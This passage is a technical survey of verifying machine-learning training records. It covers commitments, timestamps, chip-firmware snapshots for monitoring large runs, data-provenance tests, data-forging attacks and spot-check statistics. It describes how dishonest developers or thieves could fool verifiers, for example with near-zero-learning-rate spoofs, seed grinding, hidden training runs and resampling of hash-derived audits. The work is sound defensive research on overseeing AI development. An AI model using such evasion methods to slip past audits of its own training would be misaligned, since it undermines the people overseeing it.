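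If the commitment also covers the order of the batches, the prover can't rearrange them later to make a disputed step fit. The prover could still have tried many orders before committing, unless the rules require a random seed to determine the order. The root also doesn't prove that the batches are genuine, or that the model was trained on these batches and no others.

A cheater can also exploit the starting weights. Jia and colleagues guard against a thief who claims that a stolen model's weights were a lucky random initialization. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) points out that a developer could similarly report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the previous one ended.

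Shavit's remedy is to make every run generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands the seed into a long series of random-looking numbers. The verifier can regenerate the weights from the seed and compare them with the prover's. This check is stricter than the statistical test in Proof-of-Learning because a 32-byte seed can produce at most $2^{256}$ different starting points, and a trained network with 270,000 weights will practically never be one of them. The prover can still try many seeds and keep a convenient one, unless the verifier adds a random number of its own after the prover has committed. A model that continues from an earlier one still needs a chain of proofs.

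Hyperparameters are easy to adjust after the fact. If a segment doesn't reproduce, a prover who hasn't committed to the learning rates could search for the one that brings the repetition closest to the logged checkpoint. Committing to every rate in advance prevents this. Recording the loss function also helps. A thief can steer training towards stolen weights by adding a loss term for the distance to them, but that term contains the stolen weights, and Fang and colleagues observe that including it in the record would essentially be an admission of theft.

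Committing to the checkpoints stops the prover from replacing one later and keeps the weights secret until the verifier asks for them. But to find the largest updates for the top-$Q$ rule, the verifier needs the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which can't be computed from their hashes. Shavit suggests that the prover disclose the distances and perhaps back them with zero-knowledge proofs about the hashed weights. For models with billions of weights, such proofs would require a lot of computation. A verifier who picks segments at random doesn't need the distances.

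Finally, a developer who hasn't committed to the final model could have one model verified and release another. With a commitment, anyone who receives the released weights can compare their hash with the published one. This works only for exact copies, and it doesn't help customers who use the model through an online service, because they never see the weights.

### A bound record can still be false

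The spoof against reproducibility, which Fang and colleagues call the infinitesimal update attack, shows that these measures do little against a prover who lies from the beginning. The attacker draws random starting weights, places closely spaced checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, and logs a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up within the tolerance of the next logged checkpoint. This works even if the training data are random values.

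For ResNet-20, the line is about 71 units long, roughly the distance between two unrelated networks. If the attacker divides it into 7,800 equal segments, each is about 0.009 units long. The tolerance in the tests was about 0.57, about sixty times larger, so every segment passes.

Suppose this attacker has to commit to everything. He computes the false record first, then builds his Merkle trees from it. Any item the verifier asks him to open matches its root, so the segment passes. The commitments establish that he hasn't altered the record since committing to it, but it was already false by then.

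A commitment binds the prover to a learning rate but doesn't ensure that the rate is acceptable, so the verifier also needs public rules on which values are allowed. Jia and colleagues already require the prover to choose its algorithm and initialisation method from publicly known lists. The spoof can satisfy such a requirement because it uses an ordinary training algorithm with an absurd learning rate.

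A simple minimum learning rate would be a clumsy rule because honest trainers often lower the rate towards zero near the end of a run. The rule would have to cover the whole schedule, for example by listing the permitted shapes and a range for the highest rate. An upper limit would also make it harder for an attacker to fill the verifier's top-$Q$ checks with oversized updates. Even with a permitted schedule, an attacker could look for data that gives nearly zero gradients, which is how the working attack by Zhang's group got its small updates.

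The scaled tolerance catches the straight-line spoof without any rule on learning rates, because the update the verifier gets by repeating the step is far smaller than the logged one. A better test of the training step is therefore more useful against this spoof than any commitment. Commitments support the test by preventing the prover from showing one learning rate to the verifier who repeats the step and another to the auditor who checks it against the rules.

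### Precedence without a claim about optimisation

Commitments give a much stronger result in ownership disputes. Proof-of-Learning can settle these disputes only if forging a proof takes at least as much computation as honest training, which is unproved. A timestamped commitment allows a court to decide by date instead.

The owner commits to the final weights and registers the commitment before releasing the model. A thief who obtains the weights afterward can only register them at a later date. Fang and colleagues say that timestamping prevents any attack that uses the owner's exact final weights. Even if someone finds a way to produce valid training records with almost no computation, the thief's record will still have the later date. This is the kind of analytical guarantee they hoped for, since it depends on the hash function and the register.

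This requires a register in which nobody, including the operator, can backdate, alter or delete an entry, and in which everyone sees the same list. A single registrar, such as a notary or a public office, has to be trustworthy in all these respects. A public ledger that many independent parties maintain spreads this trust, and Jia and colleagues note that it reduces the check to looking up an entry. The ledger must also last as long as a dispute might arise, which could be many years for a valuable model. Its clock doesn't have to be very precise, because only the order of the two claims matters.

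The owner should include a name in the commitment, for instance as

$$c = H(r \,\|\, \text{name} \,\|\, W_T)$$

If the hash includes the owner's name, a copied commitment still opens to that name. Without the name, someone who sees $c$ on its way to the register could submit the same value first. They couldn't open it yet, but once the owner reveals $r$ and $W_T$ in court, they could present those values as their own.

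The date shows who registered the weights first, who may not be the person who trained the model. An insider who copies the weights before the owner registers them can get the earlier date. Owners can reduce this risk by registering checkpoints throughout the run. A thief can also alter the weights slightly so that the hashes no longer match. The owner then opens the earlier commitment, and the court compares the weights directly. For ResNet-20, a distance of 1 between the two models, rather than the usual 71 or so, would suggest copying. A thief can avoid this comparison too by changing the weights more thoroughly or by training a new network to imitate the stolen one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a training record cannot connect a model to such a surrogate.

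Proving who had the model first is of little use in delegated training, because nobody disputes it. A timestamp helps an auditor mainly by showing that the developer committed before a certain event, such as the start of training or the choice of segments to check.

| Item | Weakness that a commitment removes | Weakness that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Batches and their order | The prover finds data to fit a segment after the verifier has chosen it | The data may be invented, or the model may have learned from other data too |
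| Seed and starting weights | The prover presents a trained model as a random start, provided that a public generator must expand the seed | The prover tries many seeds before committing |
| Hyperparameters | The prover adjusts a learning rate to make a disputed segment fit | The committed values may be improper |
| Checkpoints | The prover replaces a checkpoint once it knows what the verifier will repeat | Training may never have produced the checkpoints |
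| Final model | The developer has one model verified and releases another | A slightly altered copy has an unrelated hash |
| Time of submission | A thief claims to have had the same weights first | The first person to register may not have trained the model |

### Who makes the commitment?

So far, the prover's own software has computed the hashes. This is enough against a thief, because the owner wants an accurate record. A developer under audit may not want one. Because the software hashes whatever it is given, the developer could train on one dataset and commit to a plausible record for another, or leave out a second run.

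Shavit's proposal therefore moves part of the commitment into the chips. It is meant to let governments check whether other governments, or their own companies, comply with rules on large training runs. A large network doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the weights into shards and put one on each chip. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) briefly stops the chip, copies its shard to the developer's storage and hashes it. The firmware then stores the hash in memory that only it can write to, or the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust and waits for a receipt before resuming work. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each snapshot.

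Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply a training transcript (data, settings and checkpoints) that leads to the weights in the snapshot. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The data and weights go into a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats selected segments of the training and reports whether the transcript passed.

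The number of inspections depends on how large the forbidden run is. Suppose a rule sets a limit of about $10^{25}$ operations, and a developer secretly carries on to twice that amount. By Shavit's figures, the second half keeps 314 Nvidia H100 chips busy for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip from the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one within a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of containing evidence, and 771 inspections over the year give

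$$1 - (1 - 0.00298)^{771} \approx 0.90$$

or a 90% chance of finding some. With a limit at the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the forbidden half would occupy only ten chips, and the inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections.

A firmware hash is stronger evidence than a software hash because the developer can't freely choose what goes into it. Shavit strengthens it further by having the firmware log a commitment to the data and settings at the start of the run. At that point, the developer doesn't know what weights the training will produce or when the chips will take their snapshots, so it can't prepare a false transcript that ends at the right weights. This works less well for online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts during training, because the data doesn't exist when the run begins. The developer could commit to each batch as it appears,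 but the developer would already know the current weights by then.

The early commitment also gives no protection against a thief, who already has the weights he wants to reach. A snapshot shows only that certain weights were in a chip's memory at a certain time. Inspectors still have to judge the transcript to establish how the weights got there. Shavit considers this harder than the original Proof-of-Learning problem because the developer, unlike a thief, knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the cost of training to disguise a forbidden run. Shavit leaves a provably secure test to later work. Until then, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, which would discourage cheating but would not give a soundness bound.

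The hardware also has weaknesses. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, which is why the plan includes physical inspections. A chipmaker might also collude with the developer and build in a way to switch off the logging. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until the firmware can make that distinction, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the developer agrees to have monitored.

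The commitment could also be made in the network. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list commitments on the network data path among the open problems and mention network cards that can compute on data as it passes. Such a card could hash the gradients that machines exchange during training, so the training software could not change them afterwards. An inspector would still need the rest of the record to interpret the gradients, and traffic between chips inside one machine might never reach the card.

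### What plain hashing costs

Hashing takes very little computation, even for large models. A checkpoint of 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, which one processor core can hash in 140 seconds, assuming a speed of 1 GB per second. Since the branches of a Merkle tree don't depend on each other, many machines can share the work. If the weights are spread over 1,000 chips and each chip's host computer hashes its own 140 MB, the whole checkpoint takes about 0.14 seconds. Shavit also expects hashing to add little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's own processing power.

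Shavit calculates that training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model of this size, would take one H100 about 6,670 days at full speed. Hashing 1,000 checkpoints would take a single processor core 140,000 seconds, or 1.6 days, which is about 0.02% of the training time. If hashing were ten times slower than assumed, the share would still be only about 0.2%, and a processor core costs much less per day than an H100.

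The hashes of those 1,000 checkpoints take up 32 KB, while the checkpoints take up 140 TB, or more if the training algorithm carries running averages. Adam, a widely used algorithm, keeps two for every weight. At four bytes each, they bring a checkpoint to 700 GB and the full set to 700 TB. A verifier who repeats segments needs the checkpoints with or without a commitment, but the commitment obliges the prover to keep the exact bytes until the last possible inspection. A prover who wants to save space by rounding the weights must do so before hashing, and can't simply recompute a lost checkpoint, because hardware noise would make the new copy slightly different.

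Zero-knowledge proofs use another type of commitment, the polynomial commitment, which lets a prover establish facts about the hidden data but takes far more computation. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a polynomial with $2^{28}$ coefficients and prove a statement about it. At that speed, 70 billion weights would take about 34 hours, assuming one coefficient per weight.

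## Can commitments show which data a model was trained on?

Auditors often want to know what data a developer used, which is harder to establish than that training took place. A training step depends on its batch only through the average of the examples' gradients, and different examples can have nearly the same average. In a network with a single weight, for example, two examples that would move the weight by 1 and 3 units have the same average effect as two that would move it by 0 and 4. Such coincidences are much rarer with hundreds of thousands of weights, but the verifier accepts any result within its tolerance. When a repeated step matches the logged checkpoint, the verifier learns that the logged batch could have produced it, but another batch might have done so too.

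A developer who wants to hide some data has the complete, true training record, which a thief lacks, and may need to alter only the steps that used that data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two requirements for a protocol that could deal with such a developer. *Uniqueness* means that the prover cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights, even with much more time than the original training took. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared data did not produce. The paper does not prove that its own protocol meets either requirement, and presents it as a first proposal for others to attack.

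### Deriving the order of the data from the data

The prover gives the verifier a transcript containing the dataset, the training settings and the checkpoints. The protocol also restricts how the run may begin. Before training, the prover hashes every example, then hashes the whole list together with a number of its own choice:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

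The result $s$ seeds two public pseudorandom generators. One produces the starting weights, and the other produces the order in which training uses the examples. The prover's own 32-bit number, $s_{\text{rand}}$, lets it run several experiments on the same data. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

If the developer changes one character in one example, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the examples. The developer therefore can't present the old checkpoints with an edited dataset, because those checkpoints fit the old order. It also becomes difficult to invent examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer would have to know the weights at the moment when training will use the example, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the example. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make examples that have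 a chosen effect regardless of the weights.

A developer might still try many seeds, looking for one that leads to the desired final weights. An informal argument suggests this is unlikely to work. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, and it fails for simple linear models, where training ends near the same point from any start.

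### Testing for recently used data

The verifier still has to check that training followed the prescribed order, without repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a network fits the examples from its latest training steps unusually well. They measure this by comparing the loss on an example $d$ with the average loss on a set $D_v$ of examples held out of training:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in D_v} \mathcal{L}(d', W) - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

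In honest records, the average of $\mathcal{M}$ over a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually declines. The verifier samples the segment's examples and counts how many had a larger rise in $\mathcal{M}$ than the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half of the sampled examples should exceed that median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000.

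A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the 10th percentile of the rise among held-out examples. Few of the examples used in training should fall below this value. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it. If 3% of a segment's examples do, the developer can have skipped at most about 30% of the segment.

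The verifier then repeats any segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% of the computation of the original training, not counting the repeated segments. In the main experiment, which had 18 segments, each repetition would add another 5.6%.

### What the tests caught

For that experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run used about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words), slightly less than one full pass through the training data. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because their developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. They tested four kinds of false transcript on GPT-2.

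| False transcript | What the researchers did | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint | A large jump in the weights, and no sign in later checkpoints of the data before the jump |
| Interpolation | Placed invented checkpoints on a straight line from the fifth checkpoint to the final weights | The invented checkpoints did not fit their segments' data unusually well |
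| Added data | Trained one segment on 50% extra text of the same kind, or 5% extra computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, which a repetition of the segment confirmed |
| Skipped data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The estimate of the skipped share |

These results are encouraging for language models. The unusually good fit was clearer in larger models, where auditors would most need it. With the smallest Pythia model, the fit became faint near the end of training, and the estimate of skipped data stopped being useful. Choi and colleagues leave the choice of several thresholds to later work, so nobody knows how often the complete protocol would accept a false transcript or reject an honest one.

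Added data is the hardest to detect. The verifier cannot test the network's fit to examples it doesn't know about, so it has to repeat the training segment that contains them. The 5% addition came to about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 books of text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method therefore cannot find copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A developer could also leave out as much data as it adds so that the change in the weights looks normal, although the test for skipped data might expose this.

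To use the protocol, the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and the prover has to reveal its data, weights and code. If data arrives in large batches during training, the prover can derive a new seed for each batch. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning.

### Could other data explain the same weights?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that a training record cannot prove which data a developer used. They were studying machine unlearning, the removal of someone's data from a trained model at that person's request. The straightforward method is to retrain the model without the data. They asked whether a developer could instead leave the model unchanged and edit the record, replacing every batch that contained the data with another that gives nearly the same update.

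Their theoretical argument rests on averaging. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. Averaging $b$ examples divides this variance by $b$. If $g$ is the result of a step on a random batch and $\mu$ is the average result, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(\lVert g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

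If two batches both give results within $\varepsilon$ of the average, their results are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so almost any two large enough batches are interchangeable. Thudi and colleagues prove that this holds for any tolerance above zero if the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. Almost any dataset can then be expanded into a larger one that a completely different dataset could replace in the record.

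The theorem concerns an enlarged dataset, which may not be the one the developer trained on, and it allows batches of any size. The inequality gives no information until $b$ exceeds $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. If $\sigma$ were 0.01 and the tolerance $10^{-8}$, batches would need more than a trillion examples. The inequality also does not rule out substitution at ordinary batch sizes, because a developer can search for a good substitute instead of taking a random one.

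Thudi and colleagues also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced batches that contained one chosen example. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the substitutes led to weights within about $10^{-6}$ of the logged ones. They considered this difference small enough to be practical, but they didn't measure the hardware noise.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They used four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, trained on tables, pictures or text. To measure the noise, they repeated every logged step ten times and recorded the largest error. They then measured the errors from the published substitution methods.

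- With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the noise was between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$.
- When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit number format common in training, it was still at least 100 times the noise.
- When they replaced a single example in a batch, the error ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the noise.

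Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot fool a verifier who knows how large the noise should be. The evidence is strong when a developer wants to replace much of its data, but weaker for single examples. Replacing one example works best when the network already fits it well, because it then contributes little to the gradient, but this is rare early in training. Each example normally occurs once per epoch, so a developer who wants to remove it from a long record usually has to replace it in some early steps too, where the error is large. This obstacle would be weaker for a large language model trained for a single epoch, because an example may occur only once, possibly late in the run. Nobody in this dispute has tested models of that size.

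The verifier also has to know how much noise the particular hardware produces. For the digit-recognition network, the error was about $10^{-8}$ on the original type of graphics processor and $10^{-7}$ on another. With settings that force deterministic operations, it was zero on the same processor but $10^{-6}$ across the two types. A verifier who set the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ could reject an honest developer who had used different hardware. In the original Proof-of-Learning experiments, the largest error from repeating one step of ResNet-20 was about 0.07, tens of thousands of times larger than anything in Suliman's 32-bit tests. A verifier who had to allow for that much noise could not rely on the gap that Suliman and colleagues found.

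They also examined whether a substitute batch could give exactly the same gradient, in which case no tolerance would help. They proved that this is impossible with one example per batch in a fully connected network, where every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. With larger batches, infinitely many exact substitutes can exist, but the ones they constructed contain values that no real picture could have. They conjectured, but did not prove, that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

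A commitment helps if the developer has to make it before training and derive the data order from it, as in Choi's protocol. Replacing a single example afterwards would then change the seed that sets this order. Without such a rule, as Thudi and colleagues point out, a ban on editing old logs would achieve little because the developer could write a new one. They add that even with a proof of every computation, a developer could use what it learned from a first run to select data for a second, provable run. They suggest restricting where the data may come from.

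### Proofs of membership in an authorised set

A prover can prove that every committed example belongs to a set that someone else has approved, which limits where the data could have come from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a zero-knowledge proof that a developer fine-tuned a public model using only permitted batches from a committed dataset. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an outside authority such as a health-care institution authenticates the dataset. The company that runs the language model then attaches a proof to each answer that links the answer to that dataset without revealing the data or the weights.

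The authority is important because a thief can make a valid proof of training with stolen data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a bank that suspects a financial company of training a model on its customer records. The company can commit to the stolen records and prove that it trained on them correctly. The bank can't show an auditor its own records without exposing its customers' data again.

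Sharma's protocol combines a zero-knowledge proof of training with a zero-knowledge set, a commitment that lets its owner prove whether an item is in a set without revealing the other items.

1. Before training, the bank commits to its set of records and publishes the commitment.
2. The company publishes a separate commitment to each of its training records, and later a proof that it carried out the training steps correctly.
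3. For each of the company's records, the bank proves either that it is in the bank's set or that it is not.
4. The auditor checks all the proofs without receiving any records.

In tests with 4,096 training records, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank, the auditor identified every record correctly. Sharma did not test any forged proofs, so this confirms only that the protocol works when everyone is honest. Checking one record took about 4.5 milliseconds if it was in the set and 11.5 if it was not, and each proof was about 20 KB. Membership proofs would be manageable even for the GPT-2 run described above. Divided into examples of 1,024 tokens, its data would need about 170 GB of proofs, which one processor core could check in about 11 hours. The proof of training is much harder to scale, and Sharma built it only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a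 deep network.

The company commits to its data twice, by column for the proof of training and by record for the membership check, but the protocol does not ensure that both commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records and submit harmless ones for the membership check. Sharma names this gap as the most urgent problem to solve.

The lookup finds only exact matches. If the company changes one digit in a stolen record, the commitment changes, and the bank will truthfully prove that the altered record is not in its set. Both parties must also get the same commitment from the same record, so the commitment can't include a secret random number. Anyone who guesses a complete record could therefore check the guess against the published list.

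Membership proofs are more useful for checking that every training example comes from an approved set than for checking that none comes from a forbidden set. A developer can get a forbidden record past the check by changing it slightly, but has no reason to change an approved record, because the changed version would fail.

### Undeclared runs and harmful data

A commitment covers only the data that the developer declares. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to control access to training data, gives the example of a developer who first trains on privately collected data and then continues with the trust's data. If the declared run must start from a seed, and the verifier can check every step from there to the final weights, the developer can't hide an earlier run inside that model.

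A developer can still train a second model without disclosing it. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol cannot reveal undisclosed models. They compare it to inspecting declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, rather than to monitoring uranium enrichment, which is meant to discover new activity. A developer could even train an undeclared model on forbidden data, use it to generate text, and declare that text as the training data for another model. The declared model would pass every check, because the developer really did train it on the declared text. Reuel and colleagues say it is an open problem to prove that a developer did not use a particular dataset or example. A proof of non-membership solves this problem only for the data the developer has committed to.

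A commitment also doesn't show whether the declared data is harmless. A developer can hash instructions for making a weapon as easily as any other data, and a hiding commitment keeps the contents secret. An authority's approval helps only as far as the authority has examined the data and judged it well. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the data, or the developer has to prove a specific property of it. Inspection is difficult because a few harmful examples might be spread among billions of tokens.

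## How much does a random check of committed steps guarantee?

After the prover commits to its training record, a verifier still has to repeat training steps to check whether they are genuine. A verifier who repeats only a random sample of segments will sometimes miss false ones, but can calculate how often if the prover committed before learning which segments would be checked.

Suppose a record has $N$ segments, of which $c$ are invalid, and the verifier picks $m$ different segments at random. There are $\binom{N}{m}$ equally likely samples, and $\binom{N-c}{m}$ of them contain no invalid segment. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

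$$P = 1 - \binom{N-c}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m} \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)^m$$

The approximation treats every check as a separate draw that misses with probability $1 - c/N$. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use the exact formula for audits of outsourced fine-tuning. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use the approximate one to check training runs in scientific work, and found that it roughly matched their measurements on three small networks. For a record of 10,000 segments, the exact formula gives these figures:

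| Invalid segments | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A prover who knew the sample in advance could train those 300 segments honestly and invent the other 9,700, so the prover must commit before learning the sample. In SciCheck, a scientist commits to one epoch of checkpoints at a time, learns which of them the verifier wants, and deletes the rest to save storage. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if the total number of checks is fixed, a scientist who has seen them all used can fake the remaining epochs without being caught.

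The prover must also open every segment the verifier picks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, a 2026 paper that uses the same formula for committed data, counts a missing item as a failure. Otherwise a cheater could claim to have lost the files that would reveal the cheating.

### A bound on the invalid share

A record with 100 or more invalid segments has at most a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. The chance that an accepted record has fewer than 100 invalid segments also depends on how many provers cheat, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

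The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are invalid and hardly at all on the length of the run. If a share $f$ is invalid, the verifier needs about $3/f$ random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid segment. For a share of 1%, that is about 300 checks whether the run has 10,000 segments or ten million, so the fraction of segments the verifier must check falls as runs get longer.

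How useful such a bound is depends on how many segments the cheater needs to falsify. A delegated worker who skips 10 segments out of 10,000 saves 0.1% of the work, which the model's owner may be able to tolerate. A thief needs only one false segment, the jump from an honest beginning to the stolen weights, and 300 random checks of the 10,000 segments will miss it 97% of the time. A developer who wants to hide extra training could likewise put all of it between two neighbouring checkpoints.

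The segments after the jump don't reveal it, because each one correctly continues from the checkpoint before it. A single invalid segment can therefore determine nearly everything about the final weights while the segments that follow it pass the verifier's test. Xia and colleagues count a segment as a violation only if that test would reject it, regardless of how much of the model an earlier false step has affected.

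Random checks are likely to detect widespread tampering but can easily miss a single bad step. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reports that if the verifier checks each item with a probability of 10%, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of catching a single bad item. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes spot-checks of fine-tuning, claims that even modest checking achieves substantial detection rates, but this is true only of widespread tampering.

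### Adding the largest updates to the sample

Since the jump to stolen weights is large, a verifier could check every update longer than some limit $u$, plus a random sample of the others. No published proof covers this combination, but a simple geometric argument suggests that an attacker who has to cover a distance $D$ with invalid segments, and wants to keep them all below the limit, needs at least $D/u$ of them.

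For ResNet-20, $D$ is about 71. With $u = 0.1$, the attacker needs at least 710 invalid segments out of 7,800, and 32 random checks will catch at least one of them 95% of the time. With $u = 1$, the attacker needs only 71 invalid segments, and the verifier needs about 320 random checks for the same detection rate. A smaller $u$ makes random checks more effective, but the verifier has to repeat more honest updates because more of them exceed the limit.

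The verifier must check every update above the limit, however many there are. Fang and colleagues used oversized updates to get past the top-$Q$ rule, but here such updates only give the verifier more work.

The verifier also needs to know the sizes of updates it hasn't opened. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, suggest that the prover publish a compressed version of each checkpoint, made by projecting the weights onto a much smaller number of random directions. This roughly preserves the distances between checkpoints. The hash of the finished record would determine the directions, so the prover couldn't exploit them during training. The prover could still publish a false projection, and the verifier would notice only if it opened that checkpoint.

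The geometric argument doesn't apply to cheating that requires little movement, such as skipping a step. ReplayAudit provides some evidence on this. The provider commits to the loss and the size of the update at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are, then draws part of its sample from the most unusual steps and the rest from the others. In 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the most unusual steps included 9 of 15 steps at which the researchers had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 at which they had skipped the update.

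Suppose 5 of 200 steps are invalid and the auditor checks 10. Purely random checks have a 23% chance of catching at least one invalid step. If the auditor instead draws half the sample from the 20 most unusual steps, the chance rises to 65% when three of the invalid steps are among those 20, and falls to 12% when none are.

Xia and colleagues also measured audit time on a model with 1.5 billion weights. For a 90% chance of selecting an invalid step, the mixed sample reduced the time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test where the skipped updates fell outside the unusual group. They chose the sample sizes knowing where the invalid steps were, which a real auditor would not know. The provider can also report false values that look ordinary, and the auditor can detect this only by repeating those steps.

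A mixed rule is therefore worth using against large jumps, but it doesn't give the verifier a representative subset in Fang and colleagues' sense. Small invalid updates can still pass, and only the random part of the sample gives general protection against them.

### The test of each segment

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises an invalid segment whenever it repeats one. If it does so only with probability $\kappa$, the chance of catching the prover is about

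$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \kappa\,\frac{c}{N}\right)^m$$

If 100 of 10,000 segments are invalid and the verifier checks 300 at random, it has a 95% chance of detecting at least one invalid segment, provided that every check of an invalid segment detects it ($\kappa = 1$). The chance falls to 78% if $\kappa$ is one half, and to 26% if $\kappa$ is one tenth. A verifier with a fixed tolerance has a $\kappa$ of zero against Fang and colleagues' straight-line spoof, so it can't detect the spoof however many segments it checks.

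The verifier also can't safely use an average $\kappa$ from past attacks, because the attacker will choose the errors that are hardest to detect. Nguyen and colleagues state their bound only for segments that the prover fabricated completely. They measure error relative to how far the weights moved in the segment, which should help against tiny updates, but the bound doesn't cover a prover who does part of the work and ends up within the tolerance.

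Sampling allows a somewhat tighter tolerance because an honest prover has fewer checks to pass, but some tolerance is still needed unless the training can be repeated exactly. An honest prover can fail on about one segment in 5,850 and still pass all 300 checks 95% of the time. If the verifier checked all 10,000 segments, the prover could fail on only about one in 195,000 to pass as often.

### Where the random choice comes from

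The simplest source of randomness is a live verifier. In the basic version of Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the prover publishes its hashes, and the verifier then uses her own secret randomness to choose which segments to check. This convinces the verifier, but outsiders have to trust that she didn't tell the prover the sample in advance.

In the full version of the protocol, several verifiers can choose the sample of steps together. Each broadcasts a random number, and the numbers together determine the sample. As the protocol is described, the last verifier to broadcast can see the other numbers first. If it is colluding with the prover, it can try many numbers of its own until one produces a sample that suits the prover. The verifiers could prevent this by all committing to their numbers before revealing any.

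A public source of randomness lets outsiders also check how the steps were chosen. ReplayAudit's design uses drand, a service through which independent organisations jointly publish a new random value every few seconds. The auditor confirms that it has received the sealed record, waits for the next value and hashes it together with the record's hash to select the steps. The result is trustworthy as long as not too many of the organisations collude. The working prototype instead uses randomness that the auditor generates locally. SciCheck proposes using the hash of the next block on a blockchain, although whoever produces that block might be able to influence it.

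With any of these sources, the submission must be final. If a prover could withdraw a rejected record, make a trivial change and resubmit it, it could keep trying until it got a favourable sample. SciCheck's ledger keeps every posted candidate and its verdict, so failed attempts remain visible.

The prover can also derive the sample from a hash of its own commitment. This needs no live verifier or outside service, and anyone can recompute the sample later. But the prover can also compute the sample before publishing anything. If the sample would expose a false segment, the prover can change one of the random numbers in the commitment to get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this until the sample misses the false segment.

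If a false record passes one time in twenty, a live verifier gives the cheater a single attempt with a 5% chance of success. With a hash-derived sample, the cheater can keep trying, and needs about twenty attempts on average, with a 95% chance of succeeding within 60. Each attempt requires no training, only recomputing a few hashes and the list of segments, so an ordinary computer can make all 60 in moments.

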